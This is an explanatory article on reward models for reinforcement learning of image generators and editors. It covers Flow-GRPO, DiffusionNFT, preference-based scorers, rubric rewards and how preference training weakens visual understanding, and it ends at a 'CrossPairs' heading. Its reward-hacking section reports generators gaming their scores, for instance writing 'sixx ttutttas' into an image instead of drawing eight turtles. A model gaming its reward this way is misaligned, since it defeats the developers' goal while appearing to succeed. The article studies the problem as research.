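# Reward models for online reinforcement learning of image generation and editing models

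## How does reinforcement learning use a reward model to train an image generator?

A reward model scores how good an image is for a given prompt, as a substitute for human judgment. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored higher. To train an image generator this way, developers have it make several pictures for a prompt such as "four giraffes". The reward model scores them, and an update to the generator's weights makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated generator then makes new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the generator the policy, and they call the training online because it uses images the policy generates during training.

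Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, in which a generator learns from a large collection of captioned images to produce similar ones, but users don't always want that. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses file size as an example. Captions rarely mention it, so users can't request a small file in the prompt, but a program can measure it, so it can serve as a reward. More useful targets include counting objects and spelling the words on a sign correctly. In May 2025, two research groups adapted a method from language-model training for image generators. By March 2026, the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) described the growth of research around one of the resulting methods, Flow-GRPO, as explosive.

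### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and remove it in steps. Their training runs the other way, from image to noise. Take a real image x₀ and an array of random numbers x₁ of the same size, and blend them:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The blend is the clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. A flow-matching network receives the blend, t and the caption, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction in which the blend moves as the noise grows. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many images, noise samples and values of t.

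To make a new image, the sampler draws fresh noise, then repeatedly computes the velocity and takes a small step against it until t reaches 0. The path follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in many of these experiments, takes 40 steps by default. Older diffusion models usually predict the noise instead of the velocity, and their samplers often add a little fresh noise along the way, but the arithmetic is similar. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes both kinds of sampler as one rule, in which the network's output times a step size moves the image from one noise level to the next.

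An image editor works the same way, but besides the noise it receives an input image and a written instruction, for instance to recolour a car or remove a person. Its output should carry out the instruction and leave everything else unchanged. In the formulas below, c stands for the prompt given to a generator, or the image and instruction given to an editor. The training procedure is the same for both, but edits have to be scored differently, because an edit can be a good picture and still have altered a face that should have stayed the same. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a reward model that takes the instruction, the input image and the output image together as input.

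### What the training maximises

The usual objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score r over the prompts and the images x that the policy π makes for them. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two models are equally likely to produce any given image, and it grows quickly when the policy often produces images that the starting model almost never would. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at zero only the score counts, and with a very large β the policy hardly changes. Flow-GRPO used 0.04 for two of its tasks and 0.01 for the third, while Xue and colleagues dropped the term by default because they saw little difference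 without it, so opinions differ on how much protection the penalty gives.

This objective uses only the reward model's score, so reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients from the reward model. The scorer can be a program that counts objects or a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text and answers in text. An older line of methods sends gradients from the score back through the reward model into the generator. This works well, but it uses a lot of memory and requires a differentiable scorer.

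The hard part is working out how to change the generator's weights. The standard tools, policy-gradient methods, make high-scoring outputs more probable, which requires calculating how probable each output was. For a diffusion model, nobody can calculate this exactly for a whole image. In 2023, Black and colleagues addressed this with DDPO, an early form of the methods in use now, by treating denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step, the model starts from the prompt, the step number and the half-finished image, and its decision is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives only at the end. In the samplers they used, each step is a random draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian) whose centre the network supplies, so a short formula gives its probability. DDPO makes every step that led to a high-scoring image more likely. It drew 256 images per training round, and it raised rewards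 for file size and predicted beauty more than retraining on generated images did, even when that retraining gave higher-reward images more influence.

### Flow-GRPO step by step

DDPO's method does not carry over directly to flow-matching models, because their sampler takes no random steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds randomness to the sampler and trains the model with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from language-model training. GRPO needs less computation than comparable algorithms, which train a second network to predict the expected reward. It uses the average reward of a group of outputs instead.

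The method first makes the sampler random. The policy can only move towards better images if it sometimes produces them, and a deterministic sampler's only source of variety is the starting noise. The update also needs the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation when the steps are deterministic. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Each step still follows the velocity but also adds Gaussian noise of strength σₜ = a√(t/(1 − t)), along with a correction that keeps the distribution of half-finished images at each noise level unchanged. At 40 steps, images from the random and deterministic samplers look alike. The constant a controls how much the policy explores. The reward rose slowly at a = 0.1 and faster at 0.7. Raising a to 1.0 gave no further improvement, and above that the noise degraded the images so badly that the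 reward fell to zero and training failed.

Next, the policy generates a group of images for one prompt, 24 in these experiments. It uses 10 steps per image instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast. The images have drifting colours and blurred detail, but the method only compares images within a group, and all of them are generated in 10 steps. The finished model goes back to 40 steps, so the images the reward model scores during training look worse than the ones users will eventually see.

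The reward model then scores only the finished images. Liu and colleagues tried three rewards, two of which check facts about the image. The first uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions are present. The second reads the text in the image and subtracts the share of wrong characters from 1, so two errors in a ten-letter sign give a score of 0.8. The third, PickScore, estimates human taste with a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images.

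The scores become advantages. An image's advantage says how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group of four images receives rewards of 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The policy moves away from the first image and towards the last, and the middle two do not affect the update.

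This formula determines much of what a reward model has to do well. Adding 10 to every score in the group, or multiplying them all by 100, doesn't change the advantages, so only the comparison between images for the same prompt matters. But scores of 6.99, 7, 7 and 7.01 also produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a difference too small to mean anything affects the policy as much as a real one. If all four scores are equal, the group doesn't change the policy at all. Black and colleagues met a version of that problem in 2023 with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", at which their starting model never succeeded. They judged that results for this prompt would probably never have improved if it had been trained alone, and that they did so only because progress on other prompts carried over.

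The last step is the update, which goes back over the denoising steps behind each image. For every step, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that drew the image. Training maximises the average, over all images and steps, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β · KL

For the image with advantage +1.41, a higher ρ raises this quantity, so training makes all of that image's steps more probable, while it makes the steps of the image with −1.41 less probable. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1, so moving a step's probability beyond that band in one round brings no further gain. Because the steps are now Gaussian, the KL term reduces to the squared difference between the velocities that the policy and the starting model predict, times a factor that depends on the time, the step size and the noise strength.

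Every denoising step of an image receives the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) states. A picture with a good layout and a malformed hand gets a single score, so the steps that set the layout receive the same advantage as the steps that drew the hand. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* calls this problem severe for visual tasks, where the reward often comes only at the end of generation.

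The procedure raises the scores it optimises. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%. Some of the gain extended beyond the training prompts. A policy trained on 60 object classes improved from 64% to 90% on 20 classes absent from its training, and one trained to draw two to four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six. Each test measures the same kind of thing as the reward, so these results are good evidence that the optimisation works and weaker evidence that people would like the images better.

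DanceGRPO appeared in the same month with the same advantage formula. Xue and colleagues start all images in a group from the same noise, because using different starting noises made their video training unstable. When they use several reward models, they compute the advantages for each one separately and then add them, because the raw scores are on different scales. In a comparison with older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the preference model HPS-v2.1 as the reward, DDPO raised the score from 0.239 to 0.297 and DanceGRPO raised it to 0.365.

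### DiffusionNFT

Several 2026 papers use a different update, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, introduced. It does not optimise through the sampling chain at all. The policy draws a group of images with any sampler, including the fast deterministic ones, and the method keeps only the finished images and their rewards. It turns each reward into a weight r between 0 and 1: one half, plus half of the reward's distance from the group mean after dividing by a constant and clipping to the range from −1 to 1. If that constant is 2, the rewards 6, 7, 7 and 8 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Then it blends each image with new noise, exactly as in pretraining, and applies the ordinary denoising loss twice, in a positive and a negative version:

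r ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − u‖², where v⁺ = (1 − β) w + βv and v⁻ = (1 + β) w − βv

Here u is the true velocity, w is the prediction of the model that drew the images, and v is the prediction of the policy in training. This β sets the strength of the update and is unrelated to the weight of the KL term. Multiplying out the squares shows that, for a single noisy image, the best value of v is w + (2r − 1)(u − w)/β. The policy moves towards the image when r is above one half, moves away when r is below one half, and stays where it was when r is exactly one half.

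The negative version is essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, rewards collapsed almost at once. With it, the model reached 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, the method was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts the method to generators that predict an average velocity.

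There is evidence that such training can please people as well as scoring models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applied DiffusionNFT to FLUX.2-dev, a recent open model, with a reward that combined several parts. The model's rating rose from about 1,133 to 1,202, with margins of error of 14 and 13 points, on the Arena leaderboard, where users vote between two images without knowing which models made them.

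### Fixed preference pairs and best-of-N selection

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preferences with less computation than online reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of images in which one is marked as better, and trains the generator to make the better one relatively more likely. Diffusion-DPO, the version for diffusion models, needs no explicit reward model. In its basic form the pairs are fixed in advance, so people can label all of them. But the generator changes during training, so the pairs eventually compare images of a kind it no longer makes.

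Liu and colleagues compared offline and online DPO to test how much it matters that the training images come from a recent version of the generator. In both variants, a reward model picked the best and worst image of each group as the pair. The offline variant always drew its images from the original generator, while the online variant switched to the current one every 40 steps. Online DPO did better than offline DPO, and Flow-GRPO beat both. In the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by Xue and colleagues, DPO only raised the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.241. These comparisons measure how much of the chosen reward each method obtains, so they favour methods that optimise the reward aggressively and don't show whether the extra reward made the images better.

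Best-of-N selection involves no training. The generator makes N images, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. From the group with rewards 6, 7, 7 and 8, best-of-4 returns the image that scored 8. Because the generator doesn't improve, every later request requires generating N images again, and the result can never be better than the best image in the batch. Online training does its extra computation once, in advance, and can shift the whole range of what the generator produces. Best-of-N suits editing, where current models often need several tries at a complex instruction. Luo and colleagues used it on several editors as a first practical test of their reward model, before using that reward model to train an editor. Best-of-N also limits the damage from an inaccurate reward model, which can cause the wrong image to be picked from the batch but can't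 lead the generator to produce a new kind of bad image.

### Reward hacking, and why training needs a score at all

Online training optimises a proxy reward, a score that substitutes for human judgment but can differ from it. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises but quality, as people judge it, stays the same or falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it similarly for text-to-image models, as rising scores on images that people judge to be worse. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of diversity as reward hacking, such as when different starting noises all lead to nearly the same picture.

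Training can raise the reward without improving the images. In an early case, Black and colleagues used a VLM to reward a generator for matching prompts that asked for a given number of animals. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals, and one image showed eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas". Newer models have the same problem. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a single preference model, either PickScore or their own model built on about five million human votes, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

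Having people score the images during training is impractical because there are too many. The standard setting in both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT is 48 groups of 24 images, or 1,152 images for each round of training. A person who spent ten seconds on each image would need more than three hours for one round, while the training hardware sat idle, and a thousand rounds would take over a million ratings. Those ratings would also be of little use for the next run, because its policy would make different images. The five million votes used to train the preference model of Ban and colleagues took almost 14 months to collect, but the trained model can score any number of new images.

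Cost also limits the choice of automatic judges. Luo and colleagues found large commercial VLMs such as GPT-5 too expensive for scoring edits at the scale of online training. The open VLMs they tried were affordable, but even the largest, with 72 billion parameters, was not accurate enough to guide an editor. Using such models directly as the reward often made training unstable or caused the policy to collapse.

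## How are reward models for images built?

People can't score images while training runs, so most developers collect human judgments beforehand and fit a model that predicts them. Usually, people pick the image they prefer from two made for the same prompt. This is easier to do consistently than rating each image out of ten, but the choices then have to be converted into scores for training.

### From choices to scores

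The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two images for one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, call this the standard formulation. The training loss follows from it:

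loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred image) − r(rejected image))

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the preferred image scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred image scores 1 point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of images like the preferred ones and lowers those of images like the rejected ones.

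The loss depends only on differences between the scores of images for the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores does not change it. A picture of a castle that scores 8 is therefore not necessarily better than a picture of a cat that scores 6. Group-based reinforcement learning can still use these scores because it only compares images for the same prompt.

The size of the gap between two images' scores reflects how divided people are. If 73 out of 100 people prefer image A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher by almost exactly 1. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets. Disagreement is common, and the annotators for ImageReward, a reward model from 2023, agreed with each other on only about 65% of pairs. The labels also don't record why someone chose an image, which may be because it has the right number of giraffes or because the light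 is prettier.

### Fine-tuned CLIP and BLIP encoders

The 2023 reward models ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP or BLIP, networks trained on captioned images to score how well a text fits a picture. Reward models of this kind were still used in 2025, for instance in the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO experiments.

CLIP has two encoders, one for the prompt and one for the image, which produce vectors of the same length. PickScore is the inner product of the two vectors, multiplied by a constant. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected the training data from a website where users typed a prompt and chose between two images or declared a tie. The site then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. This gave 583,747 training examples. The loss counts a tie as half a preference for each image. Training took less than an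 hour on eight A100 GPUs.

To build HPSv2, *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) hired annotators to rank images from different generators. Each ranking of four images gave six pairs. Many prompts came from a public collection in which about 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski. The paper used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts from this collection as plain sentences, because stacks of style words can contradict each other and confuse annotators. The resulting dataset contains 798,090 choices.

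In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt. Ranking nine images gives up to 36 pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs. Their model uses BLIP and combines image and text through cross-attention, which lets each word of the prompt draw on different parts of the image. A small network then produces the score. The model quickly overfitted the training data, and freezing some layers helped.

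A CLIP-based model encodes the prompt and image separately, then compares the two final vectors. The image encoder has to compress the whole picture without knowing the prompt, so the score can't reflect any detail that the image vector leaves out. Cross-attention relaxes this limit. Some scorers ignore the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP, receives only the image, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so it doesn't penalize a beautiful picture for showing the wrong subject.

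### A VLM with a scoring head

A VLM processes the image and text prompt together in one large network. To turn it into a reward model, developers add a scoring head, a small network that converts the VLM's internal features into a number. Scoring an image takes only one pass through the network because the VLM doesn't generate any text. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this design and has become a common baseline.

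HPSv3's scoring head predicts a normal distribution for each image's score, giving its mean and standard deviation. The model predicts which image people will prefer by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' distributions. If the means are 1 apart, the predicted preference is 73% with no spread and about 68% when both standard deviations are 1. A larger standard deviation reduces the loss on pairs where the label contradicts the scores, so a few careless annotations distort the model less.

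Ma and colleagues, the developers, report 1.17 million training pairs. Their count is better to use than that of Su and colleagues, who give 1.3 million in one place and 1.2 million in another. Some pairs come from users of the image service Midjourney, who picked their favourite of four images. For the others, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the result went into training. The image collection also includes 57,759 real photographs, chosen for their high aesthetic scores, to represent quality above that of generated images.

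A scoring head can also judge an image by a criterion the user writes. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2025) trained one on 317,000 pairs of texts, images or videos, 69,000 of which came with a written criterion. The same image can then score high under one criterion and low under another.

In principle, a scoring head can use any information the VLM extracts from the image, including how objects relate to each other. But its score comes without an explanation, so a developer who sees a 6 can't tell whether a missing object or dull colours caused it. Fine-tuning also changes the underlying VLM, and in HPSv3 it weakened the VLM's ability to interpret images.

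### The probability of "yes"

A VLM writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and choosing from these. The probabilities can also serve as scores. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, which is the probability a VLM assigns to "Yes" when asked a yes-or-no question about whether an image shows the prompt. If one image scores 0.92 for "four giraffes" and another scores 0.55, the VLM would probably answer "Yes" to both, but the scores still rank the first higher.

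This requires no preference data and only one short pass per image. The wording of the question limits what the score covers. VQAScore's question is only about content, so it gives no reason to score the sharper of two images higher if both clearly show four giraffes. Su and colleagues ask instead whether the picture is "a good image of" the prompt, which includes quality but leaves the meaning of "good" up to the VLM.

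A single probability also doesn't show which part of a long prompt is missing from the image. *DEPICT* (2026) therefore adds a set of narrower questions to VQAScore's. A VLM generates yes/no questions from the prompt and answers each one twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, based on what a correct image should show. The score depends on how well the two sets of answers agree.

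Developers can also train the "yes" probability on human choices. Su and colleagues used it in place of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this version can't predict a preference stronger than 73%, even when everyone agrees. This may partly explain why it predicted human choices about two percentage points less accurately than a scoring head, but it kept more of the base model's ability to read images. *RewardDance* (2025) uses the same kind of output in models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters, and adds task instructions, reference examples and written reasoning to the input.

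### Written judgments

A VLM can also write an assessment that ends with a score or a choice. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this with general VLMs and no training, asking for a score and the reasons for it. Later developers trained models for the task. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) trains one model, UnifiedReward, to judge generated images and written answers about images, as well as video. Its successor, introduced in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), reasons at length, one aspect at a time, before it judges.

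A reward model that writes a critique before judging can need much less preference data than one that only outputs a score. Jin and colleagues built both kinds, and trained the critique-writing model with reinforcement learning on only 3% of the pairs they had used to train the scoring head.

Most of the models described so far either leave the criteria implicit or use the same ones for every image. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that first writes criteria for each case. For a generated image, the criteria fall under prompt alignment, visual quality and aesthetics. For an edit, consistency with the original image replaces aesthetics. The model answers yes or no to each criterion, summarises the answers under the three headings and then gives a score. It learned this format from about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edits. A larger model drafted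 the criteria and scores for these examples, and experts corrected them.

A second round of training used about 4,000 preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula caused a problem here because it always rewards a wider gap between the two images' scores. On a scale with fixed ends, this pushes the scores of good images to the top and bad ones to the bottom until the scores in between disappear. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a rule that stops rewarding the gap once it is wide enough. The model evaluates each image of a pair eight times, without seeing the other image. An evaluation of the preferred image gets a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the rejected image's average by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected image gets 1 if its score is below the preferred image's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. If the rejected image averages 0.60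 and the margin is 0.05, a score of 0.64 for the preferred image gets 0, while 0.70 and 0.95 both get 1.

When a reward model writes out its judgment, developers can check it against the image, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the score. These models are slow because they generate text token by token for every image.

### Checklists

A rubric reward splits the judgment into explicit questions and calculates the score from the answers. Methods differ in who writes the questions and whether they change with the prompt.

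Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn one list for all prompts from just 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial VLM, looks at each pair, explains why people preferred the winner and turns the explanation into general rules. A smaller open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks every image against every rule, and its probability of "yes" becomes the image's mark for that rule. The score is a weighted sum:

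r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pⱼ is the mark for rule j and wⱼ is the rule's weight. Logistic regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but fitting changes only the weights and leaves the VLM as it is. A penalty on large weights pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero, and the method keeps the 20 or so rules with the largest positive weights. Next, Gemini examines 16 pairs that the list still ranks wrongly and proposes new rules for them. Ten such rounds take two to four hours on four graphics processors.

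The weights in the finished list show what the reward favours. In one list, learned from HPSv3's training data, realistic and sophisticated lighting has a weight of 1.52, including every requested object has 0.50, and freedom from random artifacts has 0.44. On these three rules alone, an image with lovely light but a missing object, marked 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, would score 1.82. A plainer image with every object present, marked 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, would score only 1.71. Another rule places composition and atmosphere above correct text or object counts when the image looks much better overall. The method learned these priorities from people's choices, so the checklist doesn't remove a bias towards attractive pictures, but a developer can find the bias and change the weights.

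A fixed list contains rules that don't apply to a given prompt, such as one about hands when the prompt describes a landscape. The judge is instructed to answer "yes" in such cases. All images for that prompt then get nearly the same score on the rule, so the rule has little effect on their ranking.

*RubricRL* (2025) uses a new checklist for every prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini lists criteria such as the number of objects or the spelling of a word, then marks each image 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the reward is the average. This captures the details of a prompt better than a general list. But with ten criteria the reward can take only eleven values, and all criteria count equally, whether they concern the main subject or the background.

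*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted criteria and finer marks. Given a prompt and two images, the model writes a few criteria, assigns them weights that add up to 1, and describes what each mark means. It then marks both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion and prefers the one with the higher weighted sum. For "three red apples on a blue plate", it might give the number of apples a weight of 0.5, the colours 0.3 and the image quality 0.2. An image with marks of 4, 2 and 3 would then score 3.2 and be preferred to one with marks of 1, 4 and 4, which would score 2.5.

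Kan and colleagues trained separate models for generated images and edits, each on slightly more than 30,000 pairs. Writing that many checklists by hand was impractical, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told it which image people had preferred and asked for criteria and marks that led to the same result. They discarded any example whose weighted sums of marks contradicted the human choice. They first trained each model to imitate the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve its marking with fixed checklists. If the example scored the first image 2 marks higher on a criterion, the model received a reward of 0.875 for scoring that image 1 mark higher, but only about 0.06 for scoring the second image 1 mark higher.

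Because the teacher knew the answer in advance, its criteria may justify a choice that people made for other reasons. Kan and colleagues warn that the checklists are not guaranteed to explain what caused a preference. A checklist may also be incomplete. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of reward models for text, notes that a rubric missing an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the feedback reads well.

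### Programmatic checks

Some requirements have a definite answer that a program can check. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the object check from *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023). An object detector finds and labels the objects in the image. A program then counts the giraffes if the prompt asks for "four giraffes", or compares the positions of the dog and the bench if it asks for "a dog to the left of a bench". A second model checks colours. The text-rendering reward in the same experiments uses text-recognition software instead of an object detector.

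These checks need no preference data, and it is clear why an image failed. But the program needs each requirement in a form it can test, such as "giraffe, 4". This is easy to supply for prompts built from templates but impossible for "a melancholy harbour at dusk". The detector recognises only the kinds of object it was trained on, and both it and the text reader can make mistakes. Nothing outside the check affects the reward, so four giraffes with five legs each can pass the count, and a correctly spelled sign gets the full reward even if the rest of the image is blurred. Developers who also care about appearance have to add a second reward that measures it.

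### Running costs, and judging one image or two

Kao and colleagues estimated how much computation some of these reward models need to score one image:

| Reward model | Passes through the model per image | Arithmetic operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| VLM judge without a checklist | 1 | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| AutoRubric-T2I with 20 rules | 20 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |

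The checklist takes about 3,400 times as much computation as CLIP. Checking 20 rules for each image in a standard training round of 1,152 images takes 23,040 passes, although these can run in parallel. Computation is estimated as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a written judgment of 1,000 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters adds 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. The delay is longer than you would expect from this count because the model generates the tokens one after another.

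The number of images a reward model judges at once also affects how much computation it needs. Models like PickScore and HPSv3 learn from pairs but score each image separately, so a group of 24 images takes 24 evaluations. A model that can only compare two images at a time needs 276 comparisons to cover every pair in the group. Its results may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case no set of scores fits them. RubricRM gives each image its own total, but it takes both images as input when it scores them, so an image's total may depend on which image it is paired with.

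Comparing two images directly has an advantage over scoring each one separately when they are close in quality. Kao and colleagues tested VLMs on the 1,000 image pairs of MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences. Shown both images, Qwen3-VL-8B picked the preferred one in 59.4% of pairs. When it scored the images one at a time, it ranked only 26.5% of pairs correctly, mainly because it gave both images the same score in about 63% of cases. Counting each tie as half right raises its accuracy to 58.0%, so ties account for most of the difference for this model. With ties counted this way, the stronger Gemini 3 Flash still did better when comparing images (70.8%) than when scoring them separately (62.1%).

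Ties are a serious weakness in online training, since a group of equal scores gives the policy no training signal. A weighted sum of many probabilities almost never produces a tie. With the rules learned from HPSv3's data, Qwen3-VL-8B scored images one at a time and still ranked 62.5% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than when it compared the two images directly.

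## Why do reward models trained on human preferences misread images?

A reward model trained on human votes can learn which pictures people like without learning to check whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. In November 2026, Su and colleagues measured this gap and proposed a cause and a remedy.

### One image, two descriptions

The usual accuracy test gives a reward model two images for one prompt and checks whether the image people preferred gets the higher score. A model can often pass by favouring the sharper image. Su and colleagues instead give the model one image and two descriptions, one correct and one wrong, and check whether the correct description gets the higher score. Because both scores are for the same image, its beauty can't determine the result. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

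The eight tests take their descriptions from existing benchmarks of visual understanding. Winoground tests composition with descriptions that arrange the same things differently, such as "a cat on a box" and "a box on a cat". WhatsUp tests position, and CV-Count tests counting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these three, the average over all eight tests, and the accuracy at predicting human votes in ImageReward's dataset.

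| Model | Composition | Position | Counting | Average of eight tests | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (no votes in training) | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 68.2 | 57.1 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (no votes in training) | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 89.4 | 56.6 |

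The first four models scored close to chance on all three skills, but 82% to 96% when the wrong description only added an object or attribute that wasn't in the picture. They seem to detect what an image contains but not how it is arranged.

Preference training can't be the main reason these models misread images, because CLIP has the same weakness and was not trained on human votes. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned CLIP models, and their averages are only a few points below CLIP's. HPSv3 differs because it is built on a VLM, and VLMs do well on these tests. Its average is 13 points below that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues scored by its probability of "yes", but it is 10 points better at predicting votes.

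That comparison may not use the right base model. Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model HPSv3 was trained from, but Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. Some of the 13 points may therefore come from the difference between the two Qwen versions. Su and colleagues' own training runs avoid this problem. When they fine-tuned a small VLM, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's preference pairs, its average fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The average for SmolVLM2, a VLM of a different design, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. So preference training does damage a VLM's reading of images, by about seven points in the two clean comparisons.

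### How looks and content get mixed

The two images in a preference pair usually differ in several ways at once. For "four stop signs", one picture might be sharp and show four signs, while the other is blurred and shows three. People choose the first, and a model that has only learned to like sharp pictures predicts their choice as well as one that can count. Su and colleagues think this shortcut is the cause of the damage. They split the score into two parts:

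r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the average score image x would get over all prompts, so it covers whatever doesn't depend on the prompt, such as sharpness. The remainder, m(x, c), reflects how well the image fits prompt c. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between two scores, which for images A and B is

r(A, c) − r(B, c) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [m(A, c) − m(B, c)]

Training can widen this difference by increasing either bracket. If looks alone put A ahead by 3 points, the predicted preference for A is 95%, and the small loss that remains does little to teach the model to count. More pairs of the same kind don't change that, which would explain why HPSv3 still reads images poorly after training on many times more pairs than ImageReward.

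The instructions to annotators also favor attractive images. For HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, people ranked images by quality and fit with the prompt, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) notes that quality took precedence. The guideline that Ma and colleagues used for HPSv3's data tells annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, not just how well the image matches the text. If a prompt asks for four stop signs, an annotator following these instructions can prefer a beautiful picture with three to a plain one with four. A reward model that gives the beautiful picture a higher score predicts the label correctly but is a poor measure of whether the prompt was followed.

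### Repairs that kept the same data

Su and colleagues first tried to preserve the VLM's visual understanding while training it on the same votes. They tried training only the last four layers instead of the last nine, and using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Both methods preserved slightly more visual understanding than ordinary fine-tuning, but still far less than the original VLM had, and they predicted votes less well. Stopping early didn't help either, because checkpoints from early in training read images worse than later ones. This suggests the decline isn't simply a result of training for too long.

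Another option was to average the weights of the original VLM and the fine-tuned model. Averaging often combines the strengths of two networks, but here no mixture predicted votes better than the fine-tuned model. On the visual tests, the mixtures scored below a linear interpolation between the two models' results, and those made up mostly of the original VLM did especially poorly.

Training the probability of "yes" instead of a scoring head came closest, preserving most of the visual understanding but lowering preference accuracy by the two points mentioned earlier.

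### CrossPairs

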